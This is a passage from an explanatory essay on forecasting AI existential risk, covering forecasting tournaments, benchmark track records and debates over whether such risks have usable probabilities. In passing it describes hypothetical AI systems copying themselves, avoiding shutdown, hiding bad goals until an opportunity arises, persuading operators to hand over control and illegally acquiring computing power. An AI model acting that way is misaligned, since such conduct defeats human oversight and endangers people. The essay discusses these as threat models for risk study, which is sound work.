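The participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts, a skill measured by reciprocal scoring, gave lower estimates. Among the top fifth, the median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.24% for specialists and 0.088% for superforecasters, though this group included only five AI specialists. Hadshar says superforecasters did better at reciprocal scoring mainly because they were good at predicting one another, perhaps because they are a small group who often discuss forecasts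 together.

### How the short-term questions turned out

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and specialists had both underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Specialists | Ratio |
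|---|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Each of the four results favours the specialists by between 2 and 4 to 1. The ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 if the results were independent, but faster progress than expected would raise all four at once, so together they may be little more evidence than one alone.

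Forecasters made the opposite mistake about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median specialist expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million and the median specialist 0.60 million. Adjusting every forecast to expect faster technological progress would have made the AI forecasts more accurate and the climate forecasts less accurate.

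Across all 38 questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. The institute says this is partly because many questions were about slow changes or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but not enough to show that the median forecast beat the algorithm.

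### Why debate changed so little

The tournament's format may have made persuasion difficult. Former participants recalled hastily written notes, slow replies and teammates they knew mostly as anonymous usernames. The writer Scott Alexander suggested that many people had hardly encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months was too little time to discuss them alongside a dozen other questions.

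In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested these explanations in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 specialists concerned about AI. For eight weeks the participants read, forecast and argued, partly on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

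The concerned group's median forecast for an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Even these changes had little to do with persuasion. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding can't explain much of the gap between their forecasts.

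Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. A no would reassure the concerned group, while a yes would worry the sceptics, who distrusted long theoretical arguments but said they would respond to demonstrations. Even so, the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned forecaster only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

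The groups agreed more than one would expect from their headline numbers. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They put the chance of a broader set of terrible outcomes within the next thousand years at 30% and 40% respectively. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. They disagreed more about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

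Much of the remaining disagreement came from the choice of reference class. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the arrival of humans on new continents, which often led to the extinction of large mammals.

#### What the disagreement means

Two well-calibrated forecasters can disagree about tomorrow's rain if one has information the other lacks. But these two groups had spent eight weeks sharing what they knew, and their estimates still differed by a factor of about 170, so at least one group was probably weighing the evidence very badly.

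The disagreement doesn't show which group is more accurate, or that the truth lies between their forecasts. There is also no single natural midpoint, since the ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of about 1.7%.

Disagreement among forecasters also doesn't show that an AI catastrophe would be a chance event in Aristotle's sense. People can disagree just as strongly about something that its causes have already fixed. If two astronomers had calculated different orbits for the asteroid 2008 TC3, it would still have hit Sudan.

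Karger and colleagues suspect that participants in the tournament looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on distant questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. Participants who were very worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. This pattern could arise without bias, since AI might become dangerous only once it is much more capable. But the worried participants also overestimated how worried other people were, which is harder to explain without bias.

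### The record since 2025

Forecasting in general works fairly well. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

Recent AI forecasts have mostly erred by underestimating progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months.

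Todd forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. This was a higher score than most people expected. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematics questions, by about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026.

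Forecasts about the wider economy were more accurate. Most forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. But they underestimated revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

Todd chose which forecasts to score, and they aren't independent tests, because most concern the same burst of progress. His explanation of his errors is still useful. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread benchmark scores. On some tests a rise from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, so a low score can become a high one surprisingly soon.

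#### A trend and a result above it

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of AI capability. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score on its index had risen steadily by 14 points a year since that release. Models without this feature had improved by 6 points a year.

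OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 137 in September 2024. From there, a forecaster would have expected a best score by November 2026 of about 150 at the slower rate, or about 167 at the faster rate. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 that month, about half a year ahead of the faster forecast. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that this is only one data point. It might be the start of another acceleration, perhaps because AI now helps with AI research, or just an unusually good model.

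AI capabilities behave like a probable event in Aristotle's sense because they tend to improve unless something interferes, such as a chip shortage or a ban. A simple trend line predicts them fairly well for a year or two, but the trend can change. A later, faster trend began with a technical advance that a line through earlier scores could not have predicted.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. Leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. A test can show little further improvement once models score 94% on it.

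#### Experts who still expect a long wait

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. It defined AGI as an affordable system that beats a professional at the 90th percentile on nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

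Those dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, and the median member of each group gave that an 80% chance. The experts' answers therefore imply about a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) of AGI by 2050, and the chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s.

The same panel had trouble forecasting progress over a much shorter period. Its members forecast the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

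This doesn't prove that 2050 is too late, because a system could excel at software and mathematics but still fall short of the institute's definition by failing at part of one profession. The choice of definition can affect a forecast more than anything forecasters learn in a year. Sarma and colleagues note that AI researchers in one survey gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

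### Whether the errors can be corrected

Some forecasters seem to be learning. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters on the institute's panel raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as the experts did. They now expect AGI, and AI that can do eight-hour software tasks, slightly sooner than the experts do, whereas superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected slower progress than the experts did. The two studies had different participants, so this comparison is only suggestive.

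Forecasters who can predict the direction of their next revision should revise now. In the survey that Sarma and colleagues describe, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier in one year. If such dates kept moving earlier every year, the researchers giving them would be ignoring a pattern in their own mistakes. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows, by contrast, that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026.

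Repeated errors in the same direction suggest a correctable bias rather than chance. If errors in either direction were equally likely, ten independent errors would all be in the same direction only about once in 500 times. The AI questions are closely linked, so their errors are weaker evidence of bias than those odds imply. Forecasters can also overcorrect. Todd thinks his accuracy improved after he adjusted for his early mistakes, but his forecast that the leading AI companies would reach $225 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

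#### From capabilities to catastrophe

Someone who predicts AI's abilities well may still predict its effects on people poorly. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between tournament participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks. The organisers had hoped that this accuracy would show whose long-term forecasts to trust.

Faster progress raises the risk for anyone who thinks AGI is dangerous, but by less than one might expect. After the tournament, the organisers asked some participants to suppose that AGI would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI specialists' rose from 2% to 6%. On these figures, even if both groups were certain of AGI by 2070, the superforecasters' median would be a sixth of the specialists'. Most of the disagreement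 is therefore about what would happen after AGI arrives, which benchmark results can't settle.

The biology forecasts described earlier were too low for AI's test scores but too high for how much AI would help laboratory novices. Raising all of them to correct the first error would have made the second worse.

De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports the institute's finding that AI forecasting agents have probably matched skilled human forecasters on its own test. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says they now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, but that researchers don't yet know how quickly this success fades on other kinds. Better forecasters would still face the same difficulty, because they can prove their skill only on questions whose answers are known, and nobody has a record of predicting extinctions.

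The disagreement between superforecasters and AI specialists will be hard to settle unless a catastrophe happens. The next large group of tournament questions will have answers in 2030, but most of the catastrophe forecasts for that year are very low. The superforecasters gave a 97.87% probability that no AI catastrophe would happen this century, and the AI specialists gave 88%. That outcome would therefore favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1. Each of the four surprises about AI's abilities has already provided stronger evidence for the specialists' view of AI progress.

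## Whether an unprecedented catastrophe has a usable probability

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor, who study AI at Princeton University, advise governments to disregard probability forecasts of AI extinction, which nobody can check. They accept that a unique event can have a probability, and they don't mind companies or academics making these forecasts. They object to basing laws on them, because a state that restricts people's freedom, for example by limiting the open release of AI models, owes those people an explanation. If the state justifies a restriction by citing a 10% chance of extinction, it has to be able to explain where the 10% came from.

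They know of three ways to estimate a probability. A forecaster can use the record of similar events (induction), calculate from a theory (deduction) or offer a personal judgment (subjective probability). They argue that all three fail for AI extinction.

### Past cases, theory and judgment

Induction works when the process behind the past cases resembles the process behind the new one. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might change by 20% depending on which other drivers it uses for comparison, which is good enough to set a price. Political events are harder to forecast this way because it is less clear which past cases are comparable. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, suggested that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change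 of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor think human extinction caused by AI resembles past cases even less. They argue that we can't learn from animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution or deadly accidents whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

Researchers can estimate the risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact by deduction. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, and data from nuclear tests help physicists work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Narayanan and Kapoor know of no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers estimate how much computing power a human-level AI would need by assuming that it needs about as much as a human brain. Even if that assumption is right, it doesn't help estimate how likely people would be to stay in control.

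The remaining basis for a probability is judgment. In the 2022 tournament, some forecasters wrote that AI might persuade the operators of critical systems to hand over control, or cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold. Others thought it might look for resources in space and leave people alone. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing wrong with such speculation, but they don't think the forecasters had special knowledge that made their guesses better than anyone else's.

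An event can have a valid probability without having happened before. Astronomers, for example, can forecast an unprecedented impact from an asteroid's orbit. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of disputes over AI risk, records some critics' overly strict view that a valid probability requires both earlier occurrences and a known mechanism.

Agreement doesn't make judgments reliable either. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models a question from a large survey of AI researchers, whose answers had ranged from 0% to 100%. The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. But language models learn from much of the same text, including people's published estimates, and they may agree only for that reason. Narayanan and Kapoor expect something similar among human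 forecasters, who may start from the tournament's published medians and adjust them slightly.

#### Whether a track record helps

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to examine whether we could trust forecasters who have done well on other questions. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first always reports the true figure. The second does the same, but reports 1% whenever the true figure is lower. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster had the better Brier score.

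The figure of a trillion forecasts is misleading, because the two forecasters in this experiment answer different questions, and most of the forecasts are needed only to cancel out the luck of getting easier questions. If both answer the same questions, about 80,000 are enough. If every question concerns an event with a true probability below 1%, about 800 are enough. So people can detect a forecaster who exaggerates small risks, but only for kinds of events they can ask about hundreds of times. A forecaster who passed that test on plane crashes or bank failures might still be wrong about AI.

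Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push estimates up. The forecasting site Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, under which anyone who calls an event impossible gets an infinite penalty if it happens. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be one in a million, one in 10,000 or 3%. The forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 1%, but Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the middle value, one in 10,000, might better express the forecaster's belief. The average is still the right figure for making a decision, because a one in three chance of a 3% risk alone amounts to a 1% risk.

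A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raises a different difficulty, which is that AI risk has no baseline that leaves out human action. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids without human action, then estimate how much a deflection mission would reduce it. But AI companies work on making their systems controllable anyway, because customers want products that follow instructions, so nobody can say what the risk would be "without safety work".

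### Attempts at a reference class

Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collects the kind of past cases that Narayanan and Kapoor dismiss. The table gives some of the results for a fifty-year period. The averages give less weight to the less relevant figures.

| Past cases | What the figure measures | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more capable species | Share of other species that died out | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
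| Inventions that seemed threatening | Chance that one causes human extinction | 0.61% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Almost 0 | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Current AI systems | Chance that one kills 8 billion people | 0 | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids and supernovas | Chance of human extinction | 0 | 0.056% | 0.005% |

Depending on how one combines the classes, the estimated chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from one in 10,000 to one in six. The highest average is more than 1,200 times the lowest. Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough and offers the figures as a starting point.

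The row on inventions shows how much of such an estimate can come from the person making it. No invention has ever caused human extinction, so the observed rate is zero. Freitas-Groff used a standard method that adds a small imaginary count to the record. If none of n inventions caused extinction, the estimated chance for the next one is

a / (n + 2a),

where a is the imaginary number of extinctions, and also the imaginary number of harmless inventions. Freitas-Groff set a at 0.5. For 81 inventions this gives 0.61%, the lowest figure in the row. Sorting inventions into about seven broad kinds, and counting each kind once, gives 6.3%, the highest. Someone who set a at 0.01 would get about 0.012% for the same 81 inventions, and nothing in the record could show that this was wrong.

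Humanity's survival of its threatening inventions so far is evidence against high extinction rates. If each such invention had a 5.5% chance of causing extinction, the chance of surviving 81 of them would be about 1%. Several writers object that people could never have observed a record containing their own extinction, so a clean record is weaker evidence than it seems. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) argues that this observation effect doesn't bias the estimates.

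Catastrophes short of extinction have a historical record. Eleven wars, famines and epidemics since 1500 have each killed at least 1% of the world's population within ten years, or about one every 50 years. The frequency of such events falls roughly in proportion to the share of people they kill, so one that kills a tenth of humanity should happen about once in 500 years. On that basis, the chance of one before 2100 is about 14%.

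That figure covers every cause, and no new technology has directly caused a disaster on this scale. The researcher who made the count used it to put the chance over 25 years at 5%. The same researcher expected AI to add another ten percentage points, a judgment based on AI systems' ability to copy themselves, adapt and coordinate, as some earlier causes of catastrophe could.

Past cases may be more useful for choosing what to look at than for estimating a probability. Most predators don't wipe out their prey, because they starve when the prey becomes scarce. Humans did wipe out many large mammals, partly because they could live on other food and hunt in groups. A forecaster who knows this will ask whether an AI system would depend on people for anything, and whether many copies of it could work together.

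Critics call the method "reference-class tennis" because each side answers the other's class with its own. Freitas-Groff replies that the method at least reveals which class a forecast relies on. People with very high estimates, for example, mostly rely on what humans did to other animals. This seems right, and it also limits the method. A range from one in 10,000 to one in six doesn't support certainty of doom or of safety, but it includes almost every other estimate in the debate.

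### What people gain by stating a number

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who worked for Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that a number is still better than a word, because people understand phrases such as "very unlikely" very differently. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible", and a reader can't tell whether that means one in 1,000 or one in a billion.

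People who state their forecasts as numbers can also compare how new evidence would change them. In Hickman's example, one person puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. The first gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and the second gives it 80%. If the attack happens, the first person's estimate of existential risk rises to one in 1,000, while the second's rises only to 10.2%.

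The first person's figures contradict one another. A 1% chance of the attack and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe after it give an overall chance of at least one in 100,000, which is ten times the original estimate. This is a slip in the example, but it supports Hickman's case, because nobody could have found the mistake if the person had said "almost impossible" before the attack and "worrying" after it.

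Hickman's best evidence that such forecasts can be useful is Metaculus's forecast of the invasion of Ukraine. In December 2021, Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade before 2023. Its users' combined forecast was 34% within days, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while newspapers were publishing confident articles on both sides. Russia invaded on 24 February. But that question had a deadline and new evidence every day, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting works for geopolitics.

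Numbers can confuse people too. Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that term only for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower. Hickman is right to value stated probabilities because they make a person's view easier to examine, but that view may still have very little support.

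### Two theories that fit the same history

In a more technical argument published in 2026, one author tries to show that the problem would remain even for a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power. The author calls a probability "canonical" if every reasonable scientific approach would give nearly the same figure from the available evidence. The chance that a known asteroid hits the Earth is canonical, because each new observation narrows the range of possible orbits for everyone. The author argues that the probabilities of unprecedented catastrophes are non-canonical.

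The argument uses Bayes' rule. Let D be a theory on which AI leads to catastrophe and S a theory on which it doesn't. Then

odds of D against S after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | D) / P(evidence | S).

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If everything that has happened so far was equally likely under both theories, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Another year without a catastrophe won't change them either if it was equally likely under both. The table shows the results for a sceptic who starts with odds of 1 to 9 on D and a pessimist who starts with 9 to 1.

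| Evidence | Sceptic's probability of D | Pessimist's probability of D |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 10% | 90% |
| Equally likely on both theories | 10% | 90% |
| 4 times as likely on D | 31% | 97% |
| 81 times as likely on D | 90% | 99.9% |

It would take evidence 81 times as likely on D to bring the sceptic to where the pessimist began.

Perhaps a perfect reasoner could choose the right starting odds by favouring the simpler theory. Mathematicians can measure a theory's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it, and each extra bit halves the theory's starting probability. But the length depends on the programming language. Catastrophe is easy to express in a language with built-in terms for AI systems that hide their goals, and safety in one with built-in terms for institutions that adapt. The sceptic's and the pessimist's starting odds differ by a factor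 of 81, which corresponds to just over six bits, less than a computer normally uses to store one letter. The difference in program length between two languages has a limit, so the author doesn't conclude that any probability is as good as any other.

New evidence may even widen the disagreement. Suppose a new model finds thousands of software flaws. The pessimist sees a sign of dangerous ability and judges the result twice as likely on D as on S. The sceptic sees better tools for defenders and judges it twice as likely on S as on D. Their odds move to 18 to 1 and 1 to 18, so the ratio between them grows from 81 to 324.

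The author also sees a separate problem with defining the event as humanity permanently losing its potential, because nobody could ever confirm that this had happened. A definition with a deadline avoids this problem.

#### A reply, and where the disagreement lies

One commenter answered with the example of a planet that no meteor has ever hit. If its inhabitants saw a moon-sized rock heading straight for them, they could work out what would happen from physics alone. The commenter thinks AI is similar, because the world already contains an enormous amount of evidence about algorithms, economics and politics. People who argue about AI risk constantly appeal to how such things work, and an ideal reasoner could follow those arguments to their conclusions.

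The author agreed about the planet, where everyone accepts the mechanism, but people disagree about the mechanism for AI. Even a large amount of evidence doesn't help unless it is more likely under one theory than the other, and unlimited computing power can't supply missing evidence. The author also thinks that people on both sides can revise what their theories say about the present until both fit it, without changing their predictions of the eventual outcome.

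The answer therefore depends on whether the rival theories make the same predictions about what people can observe before a catastrophe. Some pairs of theories do. For example, someone who can only watch an AI system's behaviour can't tell whether it behaves well because it has good goals or because it is waiting for an opportunity to behave badly.

But the general claim is too strong. Facts give less support to a theory that was revised to fit them. If supporters of one theory gave some development a 10% chance beforehand and supporters of the other gave it 40%, its occurrence favours the second theory by a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1, however well both sides explain it afterwards. The commenter is right that such evidence exists, though there may not be much of it. In the eight-week study of sceptics and concerned specialists, the researchers expected one of the best questions to close only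 about a twentieth of the gap between the two groups.

The author proposes that both sides agree in advance on an early sign and what it would mean, so that neither can explain the result away. One example is an AI system that acquires $100 million of computing power illegally and without human help. Suppose both sides agree that this has a 50% chance of happening by 2030 if D is true and a 5% chance if S is true. If it happens, the sceptic's probability for D should rise from 10% to 53%, and the pessimist's from 90% to 99%. If it doesn't, their probabilities should fall to about 6% and 83%. They would still disagree, but by much less if the sign appeared.

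### Scores that are not probabilities

Analysts can study how a catastrophe would unfold instead of arguing over one number. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* does this for four pathways and gives each a score. The score for an AI system acting on wrong goals depends on how wrong those goals are, how weak the safeguards are, and the system's capability, autonomy, access to the outside world, persistence and strategic skill. The score for misuse leaves out autonomy, since a person can do great harm with a system that takes no initiative.

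None of these scores is a probability, and the paper gives no way to turn them into one. It illustrates how the factors might combine with an S-shaped curve,

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + x)),

where x sums up the factors and b sets the starting level. If x is 2 and b is −2, the score is 0.5. If b is −9, the same system scores 0.0009. Records of many catastrophes would show which value of b is right, but there are none. A company that scored its model at 0.5 would have learned which factors to worry about and nothing about whether the chance of catastrophe is 50%.

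The analysis is more useful for separating questions that people often merge. If C is a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, E is a permanent loss such as extinction, and Q is the chance of avoiding E once C has happened, then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C).

In an example with invented figures, a sudden catastrophe has a 5% chance of happening, and people would then have a 90% chance of avoiding a permanent loss. The chance of a permanent loss through catastrophe is therefore 0.5%. If there is also a 1% chance that people lose their influence gradually, without any sudden catastrophe, the total is 1.5%. A forecast that covered only disasters would leave out the 1%, which is most of the total.

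The paper recommends measuring narrower rates, such as how often people detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time and how often they can then stop it. If they detect it 95% of the time and stop it in 90% of those cases, they prevent about 86% of such incidents. Researchers can estimate these rates by experiment for a particular system and set of safeguards. The rates may not hold for a more capable system, and an experiment can't show how often the dangerous behaviour will arise.

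### Acting without a forecast

Forecasters may conclude that some pathway to catastrophe is a matter of chance, such as an accident in which several AI systems fail together in a way nobody has imagined. They should then stop trying to predict which combination of failures will occur, but they can't conclude that none will.

*Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI* comes close to treating an unknown probability as zero. It observes that the base rate of human extinction is zero and concludes that any estimate of the threat from technology should start from zero. By the same reasoning, everyone now alive should start from a zero chance of dying, since none of them has died before. Evidence also can't change an estimate that starts at exactly zero, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Insurers refuse to cover a risk they can't price, or charge extra for it, rather than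 assume it is zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't treat the risk as zero. They want policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. But they reject restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably increase the risk. Aryeh Englander, a reader of the essay, replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that a policy should also make sense if the risk turns out to be high.

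#### Pricing stories

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) start from a problem worse than Knightian uncertainty, where people can't even list the events that need probabilities. They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those that nobody has imagined, and propose a way to move events from the third group into the second.

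An agency writes a detailed story of an AI catastrophe. Insurance underwriters, working separately, estimate how likely it is and how much it would cost, and monitor real events. The agency combines their estimates, publishes the story with the result, and starts on another. The separation matters because people who have just invented a vivid disaster are likely to overestimate how likely it is.

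For the government's terrorism insurance programme, American insurers had to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. No such attack has ever happened. The insurers did not have to estimate how likely it was, which is the harder question and the one at issue with AI.

Adding detail to a story makes its losses easier to estimate but also makes the story less probable. If an agency wrote 200 stories that couldn't happen together, each with a one in 100,000 chance per year, their combined probability would be only 0.2% a year, and that total would leave out the catastrophes nobody has imagined. Underwriters also have no record of AI catastrophes, so their figures would be subjective judgments, though more careful ones than most.

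#### Planning for the response

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments set likelihood aside and ask what they need to be able to do. It cites Britain as a warning. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's national risk register from 2008 to 2020. The country had correctly predicted a pandemic, but its influenza plans did not allow for people spreading the disease without symptoms, which is how much of COVID-19 spread.

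Planners using this method deliberately collect very different scenarios, such as an unreleased AI model copying itself onto rented cloud computers. They then ask who would notice, which agency would take charge, and whether that agency has the legal power to make the cloud company shut the computers down. They rate each government capability against each scenario, including whether it would help, whether anything else could replace it, and how much harm it might do. A government can then look for capabilities that help in many scenarios without backfiring, or that are needed only in the worst ones.

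In a small trial, Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 of their 65 capabilities. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules a government might use. When they counted only capabilities that could stop a crisis outright, the score for mobilising institutions fell to almost zero and containing the deployed AI system ranked first. They stress that they consider the rankings tentative because no capability had more than two raters.

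The method still relies partly on probability. Counting how many scenarios a capability helps with treats all the scenarios as equally important, so whoever chooses them makes some of the judgments a forecaster would. As an example of how this can go wrong, Mengesha and colleagues point out that 12 of 15 scenarios the United States once used for emergency planning involved terrorism, and the resulting list of capabilities leaned heavily towards it.

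#### How low the bar should be

The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle Challenger. NASA's managers said they aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. The night before the launch in 1986, engineers at the company that supplied the booster rockets warned that cold could make the rubber seals fail. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the seven astronauts died.

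Price considers the objection that the engineers had objective probabilities but nobody has them for AI. He replies that the difference is one of degree, because the engineers had no large trials to rely on either, and risk managers often have to work with rough expert judgments. This is fair, but the engineers had designed the system they were worried about and knew how cold affected the seals, while AI specialists agree on much less.

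The other objection is that a low bar would forbid almost everything, since anyone can invent a story with a terrible ending. Price answers that the probabilities people state for AI disaster are far from tiny, but this reply relies on the numbers that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* similarly holds that precautions are justified by even a 1% chance that technology humanity might not survive will arrive within a decade. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* criticises writers who assign a claim a small but significant probability without offering much new evidence for it, and then rely on the high stakes to justify their conclusion.

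Price and Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on opposite sides. Price puts it on those who would dismiss the danger, because wrongly ignoring it could cost everyone's life. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on those who would restrict people's freedom. Which of them is right depends on what a policy costs. If a measure removes a fraction r of a risk p, and the disaster would kill L people, the measure is worth taking when

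p × r × L > C,

where C is its cost, expressed in lives. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against counting everyone who might ever be born in L. That would make almost any measure worthwhile, which they compare to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward is reason enough to believe in God.

Freitas-Groff's range for the extinction risk runs from one in 10,000 to one in six. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, a measure that removes 1% of that risk saves 8,000 lives on average at the low end and about 13 million at the high end. If the measure does harm equivalent to losing 1,000 lives, as better monitoring or an emergency plan might, it is worth taking at either end, so governments can adopt it without agreeing on a forecast. If the harm is equivalent to losing a million lives, perhaps because the measure delays new medicines, it is worth taking only if the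 risk is above 1.25%. Governments lack a reliable probability, which they need most for policies of this second kind.
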